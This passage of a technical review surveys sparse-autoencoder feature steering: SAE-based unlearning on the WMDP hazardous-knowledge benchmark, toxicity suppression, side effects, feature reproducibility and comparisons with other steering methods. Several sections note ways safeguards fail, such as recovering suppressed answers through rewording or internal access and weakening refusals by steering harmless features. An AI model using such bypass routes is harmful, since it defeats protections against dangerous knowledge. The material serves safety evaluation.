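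Most SAE studies of "unlearning" suppress knowledge rather than remove it. Suppressing features while the model runs leaves the knowledge in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can turn the suppression off. Suppression therefore only protects a model that people use through its developer's servers. A developer has to change the weights to remove knowledge from a model that people can download.

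### Negative clamps on biology features

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which stand in for hazardous knowledge. In October 2024, Farrell and colleagues used the 1,273 biology questions to test two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. Because a model can often guess the right answer from four options, the researchers kept only the questions it answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options. Gemma 2B answered 44% of the questions correctly, but only 13.5% in every order.

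One feature in Gemma 2B fires on text about natural selection and adaptation. When researchers set this feature to zero on a question about bacteria in bats, the model still gave the correct answer a probability above 99%. When they clamped it to between −10 and −15, probability began to shift to a wrong answer. At about −20, the model gave that wrong answer a probability above 99%.

Zeroing may have failed partly because of the component it leaves behind. But the negative clamp made the model certain of a wrong answer rather than unsure, which suggests that the clamp pushed the model toward something new instead of deleting its knowledge.

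Farrell and colleagues tested whether the direction of the intervention matters. Whenever a biology feature fired, they clamped a random feature instead. In Gemma 2 2B, this suppressed far fewer answers than clamping the biology features and did more harm to the model's predictions on ordinary text. In Gemma 2B, it worked about as well as clamping the biology features. The biology features in that model may have been useful mainly for detecting the topic, with almost any large disturbance then being enough to suppress the answer.

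To cover more topics, the researchers clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once in Gemma 2 2B. They compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a model so that its activations become meaningless on hazardous text but stay the same on ordinary text. When both methods lowered the biology score by a similar amount, clamping reduced accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions more than RMU did, but seemed to harm predictions on ordinary text less. Clamping 10 features harmed those predictions less than clamping 20 or 50, but the number of features made no clear difference to MMLU accuracy.

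The researchers concluded that either SAEs or the edit would have to change substantially for the approach to work. Their test has nevertheless become a standard way to compare SAEs. *AbsTopK* (2025), for example, scores each SAE by how much biology knowledge it can suppress while MMLU accuracy stays above 99%.

### Deciding when to suppress

Farrell and colleagues' edit also affected harmless text that activated a feature. In 2025, two teams tried to make the trigger more selective.

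Khoriaty and colleagues looked for features that fire often on hazardous biology papers and almost never on safe ones. They tested two triggers on Gemma 2 2B:

- "Clamp Prime" clamps each of five features to −300, but only where its activation exceeds a small threshold.
- "Refusal Clamp" monitors ten features. If any of them exceeds 0.05, it clamps a different feature, labeled as related to refusal, to −500.

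Refusal Clamp is odd because it sets a refusal feature to a large negative value, which should make the model refuse less. On the one question the researchers examined closely, the model wrote gibberish. The edit may therefore work by disrupting the model, regardless of how the feature is labeled.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, judge the whole prompt instead of single tokens. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, works as follows:

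1. Choose features whose average squared activation is much higher on hazardous texts than on ordinary ones.
2. For each ordinary text, calculate the share of tokens on which at least one chosen feature fires.
3. Set a threshold that 95% of the ordinary texts stay below.
4. Calculate the same share for each new prompt. If it exceeds the threshold, clamp all the chosen features to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise, change nothing.

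If the threshold were 20%, a 40-token prompt would need more than eight such tokens to trigger the edit, so a stray biological term would have no effect. The table compares the methods with RMU.

| Test | Method | Hazardous biology | Unrelated MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khoriaty and colleagues, all questions | Unedited | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| | RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| | Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
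| | Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |
| Muhamed and colleagues, only questions first answered correctly in every order | Unedited | 100% | 100% |
| | Farrell and colleagues' clamp | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| | RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| | Dynamic SAE Guardrails | 29.6% | 99.3% |

Random guessing scores 25%, so Refusal Clamp left the model with almost no measurable biology knowledge, but it also reduced the model's margin over guessing on MMLU by more than a tenth. Khoriaty and colleagues combine the two effects in one score, and the three methods practically tie on it, with Refusal Clamp at 0.82, RMU at 0.81 and Clamp Prime at 0.80.

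Muhamed and colleagues' result is much stronger. Their method suppressed far more than RMU did when every method had to keep at least 99% of the original MMLU accuracy. The steered model also did no worse in open-ended conversation, scoring 7.78 on MT-Bench against 7.36 for the unedited model. When they clamped the features without first checking the prompt, strong clamps suppressed the biology answers but lowered MMLU accuracy, so much of the improvement comes from that check.

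However, neither team measured the effect on harmless biology knowledge. Their MMLU questions covered history, geography, computer science and human aging. When Muhamed and colleagues suppressed cybersecurity knowledge instead, they replaced the computer science questions with biology ones, so each test left out the harmless subject closest to the dangerous one. In the biology test, the model with their method applied got only two of 305 MMLU questions wrong, and both seem to have been about human aging.

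In another experiment that adds to this concern, they searched Neuronpedia's labels for "Biology" and used the 20 most relevant features, without any hazardous texts. This version also outperformed RMU. The labels' success is encouraging, but a filter that blocks biology in general could get the same scores and would be useless to a biology student.

### Using features to change the weights

In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) use SAE features to guide fine-tuning. They pick features that activate more on hazardous texts than on harmless texts in the same field. They then train the model to suppress these features on the hazardous texts while keeping its activations on the harmless ones the same. After training, the model runs without the SAE.

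The CRISP paper also tested ordinary biology, using high-school and college questions from MMLU. In Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP reduced accuracy on hazardous biology from 68.3% to 30.9%, but on ordinary biology only from 76.8% to 74.1%. RMU reduced the two scores to 34.5% and 67.8%. In Gemma 2 2B, CRISP reduced accuracy on hazardous biology from 55.3% to 29.7% and on ordinary biology by less than a percentage point.

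This is the best evidence that SAE features can separate dangerous knowledge from related harmless knowledge, at least when measured by quizzes. The model's writing declined more, with Llama's fluency on biology prompts falling from 1.24 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2, although RMU reduced it further, to 0.56.

Some features fired on topics their labels didn't suggest. One whose label was about flowers also fired on text about viral replication, and one whose label was about financial crises fired on text about poisoning and terrorism. CRISP penalizes these features only on hazardous texts, which should limit the damage to the model's performance on harmless topics such as gardening. A constant clamp would alter the features on harmless texts too.

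### Tests from 2026

Nearly all these methods select features that fire more on hazardous text than on harmless text. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that this doesn't guarantee selective suppression. Suppose the model's activations have a component along a feature's direction of +1 on hazardous text and −3 on harmless text. The feature fires only on the hazardous text, because ReLU turns negative values into zeros, so it looks perfectly selective. But projecting out the direction changes the activations by 1 on hazardous text and by 3 on harmless text.

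The paper found this mismatch in a diffusion language model, which generates text by refining many tokens in parallel. The selected features were more active on the target texts at every stage of generation, but at two of the three stages the other texts had larger components along the features' directions. The comparison used only 16 texts of each kind. The mismatch is a problem for removing a whole direction but not for a clamp that acts only when the feature fires, which is another reason to use conditional edits.

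*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features only as a trigger. Its system, ARIA, monitors the features while the model generates text. When a small classifier detects a forbidden topic, ARIA replaces the answer with "I don't know." Accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell to 0% in two small models, while MMLU accuracy fell by 0.5 and 1.4 percentage points.

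ARIA's advantage over the fine-tuning methods is that it preserved more of the MMLU score. Its 0% doesn't show that it made the models forget more. Random guessing would score 25%, and fine-tuning methods had already brought Gemma 3 1B, one of the two models, down to between 25% and 27%. Unedited, Gemma 3 1B scored only 32%, so it had little knowledge to lose. ARIA is a topic filter with a fixed reply, much like the fixed refusal that would have outperformed gated steering in the REINS experiment.

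Li and colleagues also traced several false alarms to features for the style of an answer. One fired on openings such as "The correct answer is", which were common in the cybersecurity examples used to train the classifier. A trigger like this may work less well when a user asks about the same topic in a different way.

Conditional suppression may not require an SAE. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a gated edit that apparently doesn't use one. The edit lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its MMLU score fell by less than one point.

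### What a lower quiz score shows

A model's WMDP score can fall because the model has lost the knowledge, because it can no longer answer multiple-choice questions, or because the edit hides knowledge that a different question would bring out. For edits made while the model runs, the important question is whether a user could still get the knowledge with the edit in place.

A model that can no longer answer multiple-choice questions properly can appear to have lost knowledge. After RMU, Gemma 2B chose option A on 62% of questions, up from 25%. A model that always chose A would score about 25% whatever it knew. Testing the model on unrelated subjects reveals this problem if it affects every subject, but not if it occurs only when a trigger fires. Asking for written answers would help, though gibberish shows only that the edit has broken the model's writing on that topic. That may be good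 enough for a developer who only wants to block the information, but it isn't selective removal of knowledge.

Rewording the questions can reveal hidden knowledge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, steered Gemma 2 2B with a cybersecurity feature and reduced its WMDP score to about 30%. When they reworded the questions as, for example, role-play or stories, the steered model scored between 33% and 42%. With their own method, which uses SAE features to guide changes to the weights, the model's scores on the reworded questions were 13.6 points lower on average. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) likewise warns that direct multiple-choice questions may greatly overestimate unlearning.

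Different measures of the same knowledge can also give different results. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned a model on news articles and then tried to suppress what it had learned. Its score on questions about the articles fell by 98.5%, but its score for reproducing their text fell by only 44%. Some of the remaining overlap with the articles may be chance, since two texts about the same event will share phrases, but someone who tested the model only with questions might have concluded that almost nothing was left.

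In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) used full access to a model's internals to recover 90 of 91 suppressed biology answers while the clamped features stayed at their clamped values. Controlling the chosen features therefore isn't enough to control the answer. An ordinary user may not be able to recover answers this way, since the researchers knew the correct answers and aimed for them.

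Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that changing the weights may also leave traces of the knowledge in a form their method doesn't reach. WMDP is only a proxy, so a lower score on it is weak evidence about how much a model could help someone cause harm, particularly for models of one or two billion parameters that had little of this knowledge to begin with.

### Toxic language

Detoxification, by contrast, should stop a model from producing insults and slurs but leave it able to explain them. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested this on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They ran a list of offensive words through each model, took the features that fired on the most tokens, and discarded those with irrelevant labels. Then they subtracted a feature's decoder direction at strengths from 0.5 to 2.5 times the feature's maximum observed activation. They did this on all tokens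 of every input, on all tokens of inputs that activated a toxic feature, or only on the tokens that activated one.

The models continued 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and an automatic detector scored the first 20 tokens for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. Setting features to zero moderately lowered the average score, by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Constant steering at strengths of 2 and above brought GPT-2's score close to zero, but mostly because the text was incoherent, as was nearly everything GPT-2 wrote from a strength of 1.5.

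The result for Gemma is more useful. Constant steering at a strength of 2.5 reduced its toxicity score to 0.11 and left its fluency about the same. At strengths of 1.5 and above, steering outperformed all five alternatives, including a prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning. The comparison is somewhat biased toward steering, because Goyal and colleagues report the feature that worked best.

Steering GPT-2 only when a toxic feature fired kept it much more fluent than constant steering did, but removed less of the toxicity. In Gemma, this conditional steering was nearly as effective as constant steering.

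At the highest strength, scores on seven standard benchmarks changed little. The largest drops were about 6% for GPT-2, on a reading-comprehension test, and 2% for Gemma. Goyal and colleagues conclude that steering preserves the models' general abilities, but for GPT-2 that can't be right in any practical sense, because the same edit left it unable to write a coherent sentence. Such benchmarks can miss damage to writing, as they did with REINS. GPT-2 Small is also so weak that it was probably close to guessing on some of the tests and had little accuracy to lose.

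Steering was less effective with a larger SAE. Gemma's toxicity score under steering averaged 0.062 higher with a 65,000-feature SAE than with a 16,000-feature one, apparently because of feature splitting. Steering with the sum of the larger SAE's toxicity features reduced the gap to 0.01.

Goyal and colleagues also asked an instruction-tuned version of Gemma about the history of a swear word and why slurs are harmful. When they applied steering only to tokens that activated a toxic feature, the model still answered sensibly, although it censored or garbled some of the offensive words. A developer would want roughly this behavior, but the evidence is a handful of answers that the researchers read themselves.

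## Why steering one feature disturbs others and lowers capability

Steering Phi-3 Mini with a philosophy feature lowered its benchmark scores at least as much as steering it with a refusal feature, so refusal can't be the main cause of the drop. O'Brien and colleagues suspect a "lack of modularity" in the features they tried, but this describes the problem rather than explaining it. Possible explanations are that a large edit crowds out other information, that feature directions overlap, that one feature can have several roles, that the edit acts on tokens where the concept is irrelevant, and that the dictionary doesn't match the model's own concepts. Several could be true at once, and some have much better evidence than others.

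### Large edits crowd out other information

In the earlier worked example, clamping a feature made the activation much longer and reduced the component perpendicular to the feature's direction to 9% of the total length. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) separated these two effects by fixing the cosine between the edited activation and the steering direction while varying the length. They tested seven models, using contrastive directions for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

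If the steered activation has a cosine of 0.7 with the steering direction, its component perpendicular to that direction has √(1 − 0.7²) ≈ 0.71 of the total length. When the original activation was nearly perpendicular to the steering direction, an edit that preserves total length shrinks everything else to about 71% of its original size. Letting the activation's length grow by about 40% avoids this.

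At high steering strengths, keeping the activation at its original length lowered MMLU scores more than letting it grow. It also led to higher perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Making the activation 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the intended effect by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

Unusual length therefore doesn't seem harmful in itself. The bigger problem is probably how little of the activation remains for everything else, though this is still a guess. Activations are rescaled before each layer, so the next layer receives the same input whether the activation is long or short. The extra length may help only because it makes the later layers' additions relatively smaller.

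The same edit also affects some tokens more than others, because it turns a short activation vector further than a long one. Adding a vector of length 9 at right angles to an activation of length 9 turns it by 45 degrees, but adding it to an activation of length 90 turns that one by only about 6. Aparin and Gaintseva found that activation lengths vary much more in Gemma 2 than in the Llama and Qwen models they tested, so a single strength setting can have a mild effect on some tokens and a drastic effect on others.

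Steering may also lower capability by pushing activations outside the region the model normally uses. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a random steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt could produce. This result alone doesn't explain capability loss. There are only countably many prompts, so even a tiny random edit will almost surely miss all of their activations, yet tiny edits do little harm. Distance from the usual region may matter more. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models capability loss as a result of this distance, but it assumes the link without testing it.

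*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that when activations for related concepts lay on a curved surface, steering along the surface gave outputs similar to the model's ordinary ones, while steering in a straight line did not. Adding a decoder direction always moves the activation in a straight line.

### How an edit reaches other features

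Suppose that the code adds $a\,d_f$ to an activation $h$. Let $\phi_j(h)$ be the value of another feature $j$, at the same layer or a later one, before the SAE applies its threshold. For a small edit, a first-order expansion gives

$$\phi_j(h + a\,d_f) - \phi_j(h) \approx a\,\nabla\phi_j(h)\cdot d_f$$

The gradient $\nabla\phi_j(h)$ measures how sensitive feature $j$ is to changes in $h$, so the edit moves that feature by about $a$ times the dot product of $d_f$ and this gradient. If features $f$ and $j$ belong to the same SAE, the gradient is the encoder vector of feature $j$, and the formula is exact.

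An edit of 9 units to one feature moves a neighboring feature with an overlap of 0.2 by 9 × 0.2 = 1.8. If the neighbor's value was 0 and its threshold is 1, it switches on, although nothing in the text would activate it. An edit of 4 units would have moved it by only 0.8 and left it off. Side effects can therefore appear suddenly as the steering strength increases.

An overlap of 0.2 is realistic for close neighbors. Duan measured the average cosine, ignoring sign, between a feature's decoder direction and the decoder directions nearest to it. It was 0.18 in Gemma 2 2B, 0.26 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.37 in Pythia-70M and 0.39 in GPT-2 Small. Most pairs of features overlap far less, but a dictionary has thousands of features, and some will already be close to their thresholds.

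The overlap between two directions is nevertheless a poor guide to how much steering with one will affect the other. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested this with contrastive directions for seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy. Raj steered toward each behavior and measured the other six, at seven depths in four models. Over the 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation between the cosine of two directions and the effect of steering with one on the other behavior was 0.29. The correlation between their absolute values was only 0.04. One reason may be that the formula uses the sensitivity of the later computation, which can differ a lot from the direction that represents the behavior.

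Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) also measured the disturbance directly in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. They steered Gemma 2 2B with every feature of a 16,384-feature SAE, then ran the resulting text through the unsteered model to see which features had become more or less active. One feature fires on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years, which makes sense because a year often comes next. But the feature whose activation rose most, by more than three times as much as any other, had no clear meaning and fired on 45% of tokens.

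Chalnev and colleagues then fitted a linear map from steering vectors to their effects on all features. They used it to build vectors that raise one target feature while canceling the changes the map predicts regardless of which vector is used. Across nine topics, the average score for text that was both on topic and coherent rose from 0.129 with plain decoder directions to 0.360 with the new vectors. Some of the disturbance is therefore systematic enough to correct. However, the topics were subjects such as London and weddings, and the models had not been trained as assistants.

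### Predicting side effects before steering

If side effects depend on a feature's position in the dictionary, we should be able to predict them without steering. Duan tested this in June 2026 on 300 features in each of four models, using existing SAEs. He added 1.0 times each feature's decoder direction at the last token of short Wikipedia passages. For each feature, some passages activated it strongly, some barely activated it, and some were chosen at random.

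Duan measured two things. Stability is how consistently a feature pushes the output in the same direction. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the model's scores for all possible next tokens in passage $i$, and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is its average over $n$ passages, then

$$S_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left|\cos\left(\Delta\ell_i,\ \overline{\Delta\ell}\right)\right|$$

A value of 1 means the changes all lie along one line. Collateral spread is the average number of features in a later layer that move by more than 0.05, divided by the average size of $\Delta\ell_i$. Dividing by the size prevents a feature from getting a low score just because it has little effect.

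The predictors came from four kinds of information available before any steering:

- the geometry of the feature's vectors, such as their lengths and how crowded the decoder direction's neighborhood is
- how often and how evenly the feature fires
- which other features fire with it
- which output tokens its decoder direction promotes directly, and how strongly

Duan combined these in a regression and tested it on features left out of the fitting. He then used the regression to pick 25 to 32 features that it predicted would steer cleanly and an equal number that it predicted would not, and steered with both groups on new passages. The table's two correlation columns compare predicted with measured values, and its count of disturbed features is not divided by effect size. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the groups.

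| Model | Correlation for stability | Correlation for number of disturbed features | Stability, clean vs. messy group | Collateral spread, clean vs. messy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.61 vs. 0.54* | 3.49 vs. 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.88 vs. 0.80* | 0.68 vs. 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.17 vs. 0.21 | 0.43 vs. 0.45* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.22 vs. 0.21 | 0.21 vs. 0.28* |

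The screened features were better on both measures only in GPT-2. In Pythia they were more stable, and in Llama they disturbed about a quarter fewer features for the same effect. In Gemma they disturbed only about 4% fewer and were, if anything, less stable. Even the screened features had low stability in Gemma and Llama, so the same edit changed the output very differently from one passage to another.

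In GPT-2, the best single predictor of how many other features a steered feature disturbed was how crowded its neighborhood was. Features in more crowded neighborhoods disturbed more features, with a correlation of 0.47, as the overlap explanation predicts. In Pythia and Llama, the best single predictor was the size of the feature's direct effect on output tokens, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.46. Khan and colleagues found that features with many close neighbors need less strength to cause refusals, so the features that are easiest to steer with may also disturb the most others, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

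These results are encouraging for screening but far from a safety application. The edits were small, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen clamped features in the larger Gemma 2 9B to values of 100 or more. In GPT-2, the difference in collateral spread was no longer significant at twice Duan's steering strength. When Llama's SAE was replaced with one four times as large, the predictions were still fairly accurate, but with the same set of predictors, the screened features were no longer significantly better on either measure. Duan used only Wikipedia text, so the study doesn't show whether the screened features would do less harm to refusal, honesty or any other safety behavior.

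### Features with several roles and fragile labels

Some off-target effects come from the steered feature itself rather than from neighboring features. Steering with a "gender bias awareness" feature raised measured bias, and some transgression features promoted an action at one strength and prevented it at another. In these cases, the edit may have changed a single feature that has more than one role.

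In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) looked for such mismatches in Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for all 32 layers. They first confirmed that the basic method works. A coffee feature at layer 18 activated on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and turning it up changed the model's answer about its favorite drink from a margarita to coffee.

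Other features did not do what their labels implied. A feature labeled "references to coffee" fired on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers turned it down in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead. A feature labeled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences also fired on the exposure of a photograph. Turning it down made safety advice less prominent in an answer about chemical experiments, but it also removed the word "exposure" from an answer about camera settings. A developer who relied on that label might not think to check answers about photography.

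Labels also failed to distinguish similar features. Layer 18 had five features with coffee-related labels, so Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms to fit each label. Only two of the five lists activated the matching feature more strongly than the other four features. Three features in different layers had the same label, yet fired on different words and had different effects when steered.

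The useful range of strengths could be narrow. With a feature for the effects of coffee on health, the model named coffee as its favorite drink at a strength of 5 on the study's own scale, named tea first at 6, and began to make grammatical errors at 8. With a tennis feature, its favorite sport changed from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2.

These examples show that such failures are easy to find, but not how common they are. Ronge and colleagues describe them as illustrations rather than a representative sample. The soccer result may not be specific to the tennis feature, because the model samples each word at random and any small disturbance could replace one popular sport with another. They did not compare the result with the effect of steering a random feature.

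### Edits where the concept is irrelevant

A constant clamp on a refusal feature stays active even when the model is solving unrelated math problems, and this accounts for much of the lost capability. When O'Brien and colleagues limited the clamp to prompts flagged as harmful, the model regained nearly all of its lost benchmark performance. This result doesn't show how the clamp interferes with solving a math problem.

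Using a feature's own activation to trigger steering can fail if the feature fires almost everywhere. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labeled as discussions of climate change that was active on 96.67% of tokens, so a rule to edit only where it fires would change nearly all text.

The special token that marks the beginning of a text can also mislead researchers who set steering strength by a feature's maximum activation, because some features fire far more strongly on that token than on any word. One feature for monetary values had a listed maximum of 156, which it reached only on that token. A researcher who set the strength to five times the maximum would add 780 units to every word.

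### Different dictionaries from the same data

All of this assumes that the SAE has learned the right features to edit. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether a second training run would produce the same ones. They trained two SAEs on the same activations of Pythia-160M, in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible. A feature counted as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

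Only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of each SAE's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features had clear meanings, so a feature that is easy to label may not appear in another run. Larger dictionaries had less overlap, and TopK SAEs, the kind O'Brien and colleagues trained on Phi-3 Mini, had less overlap than ReLU SAEs.

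An SAE can have low reconstruction error and still learn different features from one trained on more data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B trained on smaller datasets with one trained on 500 million tokens. The SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well, but only 2% of its features closely matched those of the 500-million-token SAE. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29%.

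The disagreement between runs may matter less for the features that most affect the model's predictions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, which is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, perhaps because the dictionary was smaller. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Those that rarely reappeared tended to fire on punctuation and fragments of words. Removing them had little effect on the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable features.

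The unstable features also spanned roughly the same region of activation space in every run. The SAEs had apparently divided that region in different ways. Some of the structure is therefore real even when the individual features are not reproducible.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features a model truly uses. This seems right, and it limits what a steering result can show. Adding a decoder direction has measurable effects regardless of how researchers found the direction. But if steering with a "refusal feature" causes refusals, that doesn't show that the model has a single concept of refusal or that this direction represents it. Finding the same feature in other SAEs makes that claim more plausible but doesn't prove it, since all the SAEs share the same training objective and could share its biases.

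Side effects that a developer measures with one SAE may therefore not apply to the "same" feature in another. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE might have finer features and steer more precisely. However, its features would probably be less reproducible, and Goyal and colleagues found that a single toxicity feature from a larger SAE worked less well.

### What a sound test of side effects needs

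Raj's study is a good model for a side-effect test, although it steers with contrastive directions rather than SAE features. He chose each steering strength on one set of questions, limiting how far scores on three capability tests could fall, then tested that same strength on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 9 of 24 steering settings passed both the behavior and capability checks on the new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 passed. Some of the failures at the stricter limit may reflect statistical noise. Without the second test, however, all of these settings would have looked successful.

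**Random controls.** Raj compared each direction with random directions, some of the same length and others scaled to disturb predictions on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real directions shifted the probability of the targeted answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, while the controls barely moved it. Matching the disturbance is the stronger check because a model can be much more sensitive to one direction than to another of equal length. Tests of SAE features should also include many random features from the same dictionary. With only one, such as the random feature that nearly eliminated refusals in Qwen3, we can't tell whether its effect is typical.

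Researchers should test several steering strengths and report the behavior and the side effects together at each one, because effects can appear suddenly or reverse as strength increases. Readers can then compare features that give the same benefit or do the same damage.

Raj's three-point limit applied to MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests. At the strengths this allowed, accuracy on the GSM8K math problems, which weren't used to choose the strength, still fell by 10 points on average. He used only 64 problems, and most of the individual drops were too small to distinguish from chance, but the average drop is a clear reason not to treat the few scores covered by the limit as a measure of general ability.

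In open-ended answers, Raj's steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. Steering toward refusal did not increase refusals, and hallucination increased slightly whether Raj steered toward or away from it. Some answers from Llama 3.1 8B never ended. A test should count such unusable answers separately, as the REINS experiment did.

*The Rogue Scalpel* (2025) found that steering with harmless-looking features can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. A developer who turns up a feature to make a customer-service assistant more polite should therefore retest whether the assistant still refuses to help build a weapon.

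## Are features more precise than contrastive directions, prompts or fine-tuning?

One steering method is more precise than another if it causes fewer side effects when both change the target behavior by the same amount. Weak edits usually cause few side effects, so comparing two methods at the strengths their developers chose can make the weaker one look more precise. For a fair comparison, researchers can test each method at several strengths and compare the side effects where both change the target behavior equally. They can also set an acceptable level of side effects and compare how much each method changes the target behavior at that level.

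Duan's collateral spread, which divides the number of disturbed features by the size of the effect, is convenient for ranking hundreds of features at one steering strength. The ranking carries over to other strengths only if effects and damage grow in proportion, which they don't always do. In Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly stronger refusal clamp barely increased refusals but destroyed most of the model's ability to solve math problems.

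Several safety studies come close to a fair test, but none compared an SAE feature with a plain contrastive direction. On Phi-3 Mini, attention steering happened to produce almost the same refusal rate as clamping a refusal feature to 10. Farrell and colleagues compared clamping with fine-tuning at similar biology scores, and Muhamed and colleagues required every unlearning method to keep 99% of the original MMLU accuracy.

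### Directions built from one or two examples

Templeton and colleagues did make that comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, in the seven cases described earlier. They built each contrastive direction from only one or two examples on each side and tuned its strength by hand, raising it when nothing changed and lowering it when the text became nonsense.

Contrastive directions worked about as well as features for gender bias awareness and agreement, but failed for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine. The researchers also couldn't tell what the directions represented from the texts that activated them most.

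These failures aren't surprising, because a direction built from two sentences includes everything that differs between them, such as length, topic and tone. If the irrelevant differences are random, averaging over $n$ pairs shrinks them by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so with 72 pairs they would be about an eighth as large as with one. Templeton and colleagues therefore limited their claim to directions built from a few examples and left a rigorous comparison to future work.

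### AxBench

*AxBench*, released in January 2025, made a much larger comparison. It took its concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, so every concept had a matching SAE feature. It sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which expressed it. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts for less than \$0.00006 each.

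In the steering test, where the model had to work the concept into its answers, the researchers used ten instructions per concept. They tried 14 strengths, used five of the instructions to choose the best one for each method and concept, and scored the method on the other five. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades described earlier, for presence of the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$):

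$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Grades of 2, 1 and 2 give an overall score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any grade is zero, the overall score is zero, so a fluent answer that ignores the concept and an incoherent answer about the concept both score zero.

The baselines included a prompt that a language model wrote for each concept and three kinds of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning changes all the model's weights, LoRA trains a small set of additional weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to the activations. The researchers also introduced ReFT-r1, which uses the labelled texts to learn one direction that both detects the concept and makes the model write about it.

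| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | – | – | 0.637 | 0.714 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Contrastive direction | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
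| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.132 |

Contrastive directions beat SAE features on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half, and most of their advantage came from the earlier layer of each model. But neither method worked well. SAE features averaged 0.165, and the lowest possible score above zero is 1, so at most 16.5% of answers steered with them scored above zero. With contrastive directions, at most 23.9% did.

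The training texts probably put contrastive directions at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and the Gemma model wrote the negative ones, so each direction presumably included the difference between the two models' writing styles. The negative examples also mixed ordinary text, code and math, while the positive ones were in whichever genre suited the concept. Better-matched examples might have widened their lead over features.

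ReFT-r1 also steers along a single direction, yet it scored more than three times as high as the SAE features. Steering along a single direction can therefore work much better with a good direction than the SAE results suggest.

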